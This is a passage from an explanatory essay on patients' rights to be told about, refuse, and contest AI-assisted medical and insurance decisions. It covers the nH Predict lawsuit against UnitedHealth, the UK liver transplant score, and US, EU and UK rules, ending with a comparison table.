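*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 focus groups with 87 patients, held between November 2019 and February 2020. They were generally enthusiastic about AI but wanted to choose whether clinicians used it in their care. They also wanted to be able to dispute its recommendations and correct any that were wrong. Some had found serious mistakes in their own medical records, including procedures they had never had, and worried about software learning from those records.

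Most participants expected their doctor to protect them from the software's errors and to keep the final say. One said that the doctor is always responsible and that the AI is "just a tool". These views suggest that many patients would rather have a doctor contest the software for them than do it themselves. However, the experiments in which wrong advice misled experienced physicians cast doubt on whether doctors can provide that protection.

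The findings are weak evidence of how many patients hold these views. About 93% of the participants were white, 87% had more than a high-school education and nearly half had worked in health care. None knew of AI having affected their own care, and the discussions took place before chatbots were in common use. People who say they want a right to object may also never use it.

### Four rights that people confuse

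The participants' wishes involve several separate rights, and a patient can have one without the others.

A patient's ability to contest a recommendation depends first on a right to know how AI is used. In *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) thinks this right should cover where AI enters a patient's care, which decisions it can influence and which remain under human control. A poster in the waiting room saying "we use AI" would not be enough. The man on the surgical ward needed to hear that software was scoring him for sepsis, and that the absence of an alert did not mean someone had checked him.

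A right to refuse lets the patient keep AI out of her care. It protects people who distrust the technology or its use of their data, but it doesn't correct a mistake. Refusing the sepsis score would only have removed one possible source of warning unless the hospital offered a substitute, such as more frequent checks by a nurse. Refusal can also disadvantage other patients. If a breast-screening service has replaced one of its two human readers with software, a woman who refuses the software needs a second radiologist, who then has less time for other women's scans. Under Ploug and Holm's condition of proportionality, a hospital could take that into account.

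A patient can seek a second opinion, and doctors disagree often enough to make this worthwhile. *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities* (Benbassat, 2019) cites studies in which two experts interpreted 22% to 57% of scans differently. But a different opinion is not necessarily better. In an Israeli survey discussed in the paper, 56% of people who had sought a second opinion said it differed from the first. Of those, 91% preferred the second, though this preference may partly reflect their reasons for seeking it.

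Human review differs from a second opinion because the reviewer can change the decision. Yu, like Di Palma and colleagues, thinks a clinician must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the decision, not merely be present. A second specialist may have no power to change a hospital's waiting list or an insurer's refusal to pay.

For a patient who is getting worse overnight, the most useful review may be one that doesn't involve the software. Under Martha's Rule, which NHS England began introducing in 2024, patients and families can ask a critical-care team from outside the ward for an urgent review at any hour. The man's wife could have asked for one without knowing that his score was 31, as long as she was with him or he had phoned her, and she knew that she could ask.

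### Who can use these rights

Yu states the main objection to relying on patients' rights, which is that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. Being able to contest a result also means little when nobody is available to reconsider it. A rural clinic may have one scanner, one software package and no radiologist on site, so a patient who objects to the software's reading must travel a long way for another or go without.

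A patient who is unconscious, delirious or very young cannot exercise any of these rights alone, and in an emergency a long conversation about software could cause harm. Relatives can speak for a patient, but Yu points out that they may disagree with one another or with the doctors. For example, a teenager might be happy for AI to help with her diagnosis when her parents are not.

The patients with the most to gain from contesting a recommendation may be the least likely to do so. Benbassat reports that people with less education and lower social status seek second opinions less often, and that doctors mention the option more often to young and educated patients. Yet poorer and older people are more often seriously ill. Other patients hold back because they are in shock, short of time, overwhelmed with information or afraid of damaging their relationship with the doctor. Benbassat wants doctors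 to encourage second opinions and to arrange a further appointment for questions. That would help, but it depends on the doctor who gave the first opinion.

This strengthens the case for the automatic checks on rising scores suggested earlier. Patients would benefit from these checks whether or not they were well, confident or educated enough to ask. Their right to complain would still be useful for problems the hospital had not thought to look for.

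### The dispute over nH Predict

Ploug and Holm's requirements are meant for diagnosis, where the decision is supposed to serve the patient's interests. They suggest that stricter requirements may be needed where interests conflict, such as in law and finance. Health care has such conflicts too. A participant in Richardson's focus groups asked, "Is insurance only gonna cover what the machine says it is".

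Ten American patients or their families make a related complaint in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the parent of UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private companies provide the public health insurance that mainly serves people over 65. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool that predicts how much care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility, a patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a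 year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgement while knowing that it was unreliable. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports their allegation that patients who appealed overturned more than 90% of claim denials and over 80% of refusals to authorise care in advance. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only the denials that someone challenged, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so it is not the "90% error rate" that some social-media posts describe.

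UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. In a statement quoted in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company said that medical directors make those decisions and that staff use the tool to help patients and families plan care.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims, so the court can consider whether the company did what they said. The plaintiffs then sought the company's internal documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve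 and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also provide records of its internal AI review board and of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. It does not have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, because the magistrate judge was not persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims.

The plaintiffs can therefore try to prove who made the decisions without seeing the calculation. In Ploug and Holm's terms, their case concerns the division of labour. They have not yet proved who made the decisions, and the March order expressly left open whether nH Predict determines coverage. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth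 Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) bases that defence on the filed rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth continues to deny all liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026).

Official figures on appeals are more reliable than those in the complaint but measure something slightly different. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests in June 2024 for admission to a skilled nursing facility, whereas the lawsuit is largely about insurers ending payment for patients already receiving care. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

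For every 1,000 requests:

- Denied: 120.
- Appealed: 0.18 × 120 ≈ 22.
- Reversed: 0.95 × 22 ≈ 21.
- Never appealed: 120 − 22 = 98.

Nobody knows how many of the 98 were wrong. If only a third were, that would be about 33 people, more than the appeals helped.

NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% of those that insurers processed themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials that were appealed. The inspector general's summary does not mention nH Predict, so this figure is not the tool's error rate. The overall reversal rate was 95%, which means that the problem was not confined to naviHealth. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports much lower reversal rates elsewhere in post-acute care, with insurers reversing 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for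 inpatient rehabilitation.

An appeal can evidently succeed without anyone explaining the software, as long as the reviewer looks at the patient's needs and has the power to pay. Most people never reached such a reviewer. The plaintiffs describe repeated denials so exhausting that some patients became sicker or died during the process. Insurers also refused 40% of requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else, and many of these residents are too frail to appeal on their own.

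### The dispute over the liver score

Britain's liver-allocation score, a formula that people can still follow, presents nearly the opposite difficulty. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in 2018. It estimates how long each patient would survive with and without an available liver, counting only the first five years, and favours the patient with the largest difference.

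Suppose a 30-year-old woman would live for three years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 62-year-old man would live for one year without and 12 years with. She would gain 32 years and he would gain 11. If only the first five years count, she gains two and he gains four, so he gets the liver. The real score uses probabilities of survival, but the limit tends to have the same effect.

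In 2023 the Financial Times reported complaints about the score's effect on younger patients. The following year the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and colleagues criticised the five-year limit in an essay, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Nobody disputes that the limit exists, but it is less certain how much of any difference in waiting times it causes, since younger patients also tend to have different liver diseases. The man in the example does have the more urgent need, and NHS Blood and Transplant argues that the score reduces deaths on the waiting list by directing livers to people who would otherwise die soon.

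Outsiders could make this criticism because the formula is public. That is an advantage over a secret model, but it does little to help the woman of 30. If every fact about her is correct, her objection is to the rule, and no review of her case can answer it. Moving her up the list as an exception would also move someone else down without giving that person a say.

The patient has to take her complaint to the people who set the rule, who need to hear from patients of different ages before setting it. They could publish how the ranking would change with a limit of ten years instead of five, and how many more people would be expected to die while waiting. Patients could then argue about which deaths and which lost years it is most important to prevent.

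## What do current rules require?

Ploug and Holm's thirteen items are a proposal, and a hospital can refuse to answer a patient's questions about its software unless a law requires it to answer, which few laws do. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, most rules on clinical software require the developer to give information to a regulator or to the hospital. Patients have stronger rights to be given reasons and to have a decision reviewed when an insurer refuses to pay or when the decision is fully automated, but neither happened to the man on the surgical ward.

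### The American exemption for advice a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. Congress took some decision support out of that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. Developers can sell exempt software without FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the law firm Hooper Lundy set out the criteria, and the software must meet all four:

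1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

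The ban on analysing images rules out all three radiology tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied. An alert warning a transplant physician about a drug could qualify if it showed her the rule and the laboratory result that triggered it.

Independent review is the closest American device law comes to requiring explainability, but it is only a condition of exemption from device regulation. A developer that cannot or will not show the basis of its software's recommendations can still sell the product if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices. For many products, these include a review before sale, which an opaque model can pass.

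This arrangement partly follows Alex London's view, since it accepts evidence in place of an explanation. But it also accepts an explanation without evidence, because software that meets all four criteria can reach a doctor without the FDA having seen any test of whether it works. A doctor who sees that a score added ten points for a fast pulse has reviewed its basis, but she cannot tell whether ten was the right number.

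The exemption also depends on what the developer intends. The FDA looks at the design and labelling, and the developer does not have to show that busy clinicians review anything. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues sometimes repeated the model's mistakes even when they were shown its explanations.

### The FDA's changes of January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. Guidance does not bind the courts, but it shows developers how the agency interprets the law and when it plans to act. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this large.

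Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave a single specific recommendation rather than a list of options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

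Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute. Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, and the FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules against it. Gonzalez and Newberger add that the agency could reverse that choice. The FDA also did not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) also observes, so developers will make the first judgement about what the term covers. Software that recommended a double mastectomy should not qualify for this enforcement discretion if a reasonable doctor would also offer the patient less extensive surgery.

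The loss of the old preference for lists may not matter much to patients, given how badly the ranked list did in Spitzer's study.

The FDA also dropped its statement that any risk score for a specific disease is a device. Gonzalez and Newberger describe one of its new examples, software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not enforce device rules against this software, but would require review if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's examples of software it would not enforce the rules against also include one that estimates long-term risks after a lung transplant. Nobody outside the agency knows how far in the future a predicted event must be for the software to avoid review.

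The FDA now considers urgency mainly under the criterion on independent review. When it judges whether a clinician can review the basis of the software's advice, it considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must decide. It deleted most of its earlier references to urgency from the criterion on recommendations, though its examples still treat urgent software as failing both criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger expect little practical change, because urgent software already counted as a device. Considering urgency under independent review is more logical, since the problem with urgent advice is that the clinician has no time to check it.

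The sepsis score on the surgical ward might meet the first criterion, because nurses took the man's pulse and temperature at intervals and the FDA does not generally regard occasional readings as a "pattern". But a sepsis warning calls for action within hours, and nobody at the hospital could see how the model reached 31, so the score would almost certainly be a device in the United States.

### How much the developer must disclose

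The FDA recommends that, to meet the criterion on independent review, the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patients it suits and the inputs it needs. Frier Levitt also lists a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The 2022 guidance also recommended flagging an individual patient's missing or unexpected data, and Gonzalez and Newberger report that most of the 2022 recommendations remain.

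The new guidance calls for less detail. Developers can summarise their general approach at a level that suits the user, put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading them. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or secret algorithms. A short summary is sensible for a doctor with little time, but a hospital's technical team needs a more detailed description, and the criterion is not written for that team.

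None of these rules lets a clinician or patient demand that anyone reconsider a recommendation. The FDA can send a developer a warning letter or seek to have a product removed from the market. Doctors and patients can report a faulty device to the agency, but its response concerns the product and will usually come long after the patient has left hospital.

These criteria are hard to apply to language models. An assistant can cite a guideline and the relevant facts from the record, which lets a doctor review the medical grounds for its advice. But those grounds may not be what produced the advice, and the statute does not specify whether the "basis" is the cited grounds or the process that produced the advice. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor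 them afterwards. The paper creates no duties, so developers must work with the existing criteria for now.

### Model cards in records software

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, comes closer to what a hospital's technical team needs. It covers predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health-records software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers must provide detailed "source attributes", which officials compare to a model card. These include the model's purpose and inputs, the data used to develop it, tests of accuracy and fairness, and plans for updates.

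The duty took effect at the start of 2025. Developers must give the information to the hospitals and clinicians who use the software, but patients have no right to see it. The government enforces the rule through certification, which qualifies records software for federal incentive programmes. A committee considering version 1 of the Epic sepsis model could have used a list like this to see that the model's inputs included antibiotics.

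ASTP/ONC's proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5) would remove all the model-card requirements. ASTP/ONC published it on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. It was still a proposal in late August, so the requirements remained in force.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency justified its proposal to drop the model card requirement by citing a lack of proven clinical usefulness and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI. The cards are better judged by whether they help hospitals choose, set up and monitor models more carefully than by whether doctors open them during ward rounds, which few probably do. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when the agency proposed to drop it, which is little time to find out whether the cards help hospitals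 in this way.

### The American rule on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every American hospital. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", including paper charts and simple formulas as well as AI. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination.

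Unlike the FDA's rules and HTI-1, this duty falls on the deployer. It does not require the deployer to explain individual results, and a patient cannot use it to have a recommendation reconsidered. A patient can, however, complain to the federal health department's civil rights office, which can investigate the hospital and ultimately threaten its funding.

A hospital cannot search for these inputs unless the developer discloses them, so repealing the model-card rule would make the search harder. A hospital that only checked the list of inputs for race would also miss the problem with the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which did not use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a tool like that.

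### American insurers

The law is more demanding when an insurer uses software to decide whether to pay. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer can use AI, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and cannot rely solely on group data. Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance and let state inspectors examine the tool.

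California's SB 1120 regulates who makes coverage decisions and what they consider, but it does not require anyone to explain the algorithm. Other California rules already require insurers to give clinical reasons for a denial. They also let patients request an independent medical review, so a patient can get a denial overturned without learning anything about the software.

Several other states have passed similar laws. Texas, for instance, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, in whole or in part. These laws leave large gaps because federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and from applying insurance rules to employers that pay for their workers' care directly. The patients in the nH Predict lawsuit could not have relied on SB 1120 even if they had lived in California.

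Those patients had federal protection instead. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base medical-necessity decisions on each patient's circumstances, and the Medicare agency has told them that an algorithm that ignores those circumstances does not comply. Insurers must also give specific reasons for a denial and allow appeals, but most denials go unchallenged, according to the inspector general's figures.

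### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to risk. A system used in health care can be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, or if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Under EU device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. The Act calls the developer a "provider".

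The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of patients. The developer must also describe the system's technical ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

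Because of that qualification, a developer can plausibly comply with Article 13 even if nobody can interpret its model. The developer would need to tell the hospital what a score of 31 means in practice, how often patients with that score develop sepsis, and when to distrust it. The wording does not clearly require the developer to show what produced the score. Article 13 therefore mainly requires explanations of the model and its testing, which developers can provide even for an opaque system.

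Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The ability to override does not provide contestability, because the article does not require anyone to consider whether a clinician was right to override the system.

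The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital to follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers health, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. These duties match several conditions Di Palma and colleagues set for real oversight, but they do not include protection for a clinician who disagrees or a reviewer who has to respond.

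On the surgical ward, Article 26 would have required the hospital to assign a suitable person to oversee the score. It is less clear whether the required "support" would have included enough staff to watch patients whose scores were rising but still below the threshold. The hospital would also have had to keep the system's logs for six months, or longer if other laws or the system's purpose required it. If only six months were required, the hospital could have deleted the logs before a patient with lasting kidney damage found a lawyer.

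National authorities will enforce these articles. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, although each country decides to what extent it fines public bodies. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the authority does not have to reconsider the complainant's treatment.

### Postponed duties and old systems

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change their wording but postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

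Even then, many hospitals will be using software that is exempt from the new duties. The Act will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, if one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. A hospital could therefore buy an unchanged sepsis model in 2030 without the duties applying to either the hospital or the seller. Systems meant for use by public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline may apply to many public hospitals, depending on whether countries classify them as public authorities.

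The grace period could also discourage developers from improving their models. A European developer could keep its exemption by leaving a mediocre model alone, but would lose it by making a significant change, which would presumably include one like Epic's move from version 1 to version 2 of its sepsis model.

The duties for medical devices may also be reduced before they take effect. The amendment requires the European Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product laws give at least equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements. That power covers Articles 13 and 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act where almost none of its high-risk rules apply directly. The July amendment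 made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

European device law already requires developers to have clinical evidence and to warn users of remaining risks. One part of the AI Act also applies now, and requires hospitals to support their staff's "AI literacy", though under the amended wording they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Who has a right to an explanation in Europe

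The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or rights.

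The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a system is not covered merely because it is a medical device. Annex III includes emergency triage, health-insurance pricing and public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for health services, but not diagnosis or treatment in general. The hospital's duty in Article 26 to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them also applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

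If the 58-year-old woman whose triage software rated her as low risk for sepsis had gone to a hospital in the EU, she could have asked what part the software played and why staff saw other patients first. The hospital would have had to tell her about the low rating, but it could have argued that why the model discounted her confusion was not a main element of the hospital's decision. The man on the surgical ward, who had the same disease, could not have asked for this explanation even at the same hospital, because a ward score is not emergency triage. No alert appeared either, so it would be hard to identify a decision based on his score.

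Some developers may try to keep a system out of Annex III's high-risk class by arguing that it does only a minor or preparatory task. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that people affected by such a system would lose the right to an explanation. This risk is greater for administrative software than for triage systems, because the Act does not allow the argument for systems that profile people, and assessing someone's health by computer normally counts as profiling.

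It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The July amendment postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set the duties of developers and deployers, but Article 86 is in a later chapter and, read literally, has applied since 2 August 2026. A patient who invoked it now would probably have to wait, because her claim would depend on a definition that does not apply until December 2027, and the grace period seems to protect systems already in use.

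Article 86 also gives patients a right to an explanation of a decision, but not to a review of it. A patient who learns that the software misread her record still needs another law, or a willing doctor, to get the decision changed.

### Decisions a computer makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, includes a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Such decisions can use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

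Article 22 seems not to apply to most of the systems described so far, because clinicians make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's probability of repaying a loan, and a bank then refused her credit. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

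A hospital and its software supplier could be in much the same position, though the Court of Justice has not ruled on a clinical score. If staff nearly always did what a triage score indicated, a patient could argue that the score had decided her place in the queue. That argument would fail for AI Consult in Kenya, even under European law, because clinicians so often departed from its advice. The case of the man on the surgical ward is the hardest to judge. The software alone determined that nobody would receive an alert, but people had set the threshold, and nurses and doctors could still have looked at him.

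If Article 22 does apply, the patient can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. The court explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company's supplier had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

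An opaque clinical model can realistically meet that standard, because a technical team can rerun a patient's record with different readings. The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. Data protection authorities can order compliance and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can sue for compensation.

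### The British position

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate nearly all the systems discussed here. Developers must show that their product is safe and performs as they claim, and must supply the information people need to use it safely. The regulations do not require explanations of individual outputs or give anyone a right to have an output reconsidered. Much decision-support software falls into the lowest risk class, where developers assess their own compliance.

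Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, which can restrict a product or have it withdrawn. In 2024, the agency and its American and Canadian counterparts published voluntary principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission on regulating AI in health care. The commission was due to recommend a new framework in 2026, but its recommendations do not change developers' duties until ministers or Parliament act on them.

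In England, NHS safety standards for health software require both the developer and the organisation installing it to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. An alert threshold that will miss some surgical patients is an obvious hazard to log, so the standards could have required the hospital to record its reasons for setting it. They do not require the hospital to show those reasons to patients, though the duty of candour would apply after serious harm.

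The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also rewrote the UK version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person had any "meaningful involvement" in it. Patients can still ask for human intervention and contest such a decision, and stricter limits remain for health data. A doctor who approves outputs without time to read them may not count as meaningfully involved, so patients could keep these rights even when a doctor has formally approved the decision.

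The table covers duties that apply before anyone sues, and so leaves out the Product Liability Directive.

| Rule | Duty to explain | Right to contest | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | Developer lets clinicians review the basis of advice, but only if it wants the exemption | None | Law since 2016, new guidance since January 2026 |
| US model-card rule (HTI-1) | Developer describes predictive models to users of certified records software | None | Since early 2025, repeal proposed |
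| US Section 1557 rule | None; hospital looks for and reduces discrimination | Complaint about discrimination, not review of a recommendation | Since May 2025 |
| California's SB 1120 | None about the algorithm; other state rules require reasons for denials | Independent medical review under other state rules | Since January 2025 |
| US Medicare Advantage rules | Insurer gives specific reasons for a denial | Appeal | In force |
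| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developer helps the hospital interpret outputs | None | December 2027 for Annex III uses, August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Hospital tells patients about Annex III systems | Staff can override; nobody has to review the disagreement | Same dates as Article 13 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer explains decisions based on Annex III systems | None | Formally August 2026, in practice probably December 2027 |
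| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Information about the logic of solely automated decisions | Human intervention and a right to contest | Since 2018 |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Developer supplies information for safe use | None | In force, reform under discussion |
| UK data protection law | Information about solely automated decisions | Human intervention and a right to contest | In force, revised by the 2025 Act |
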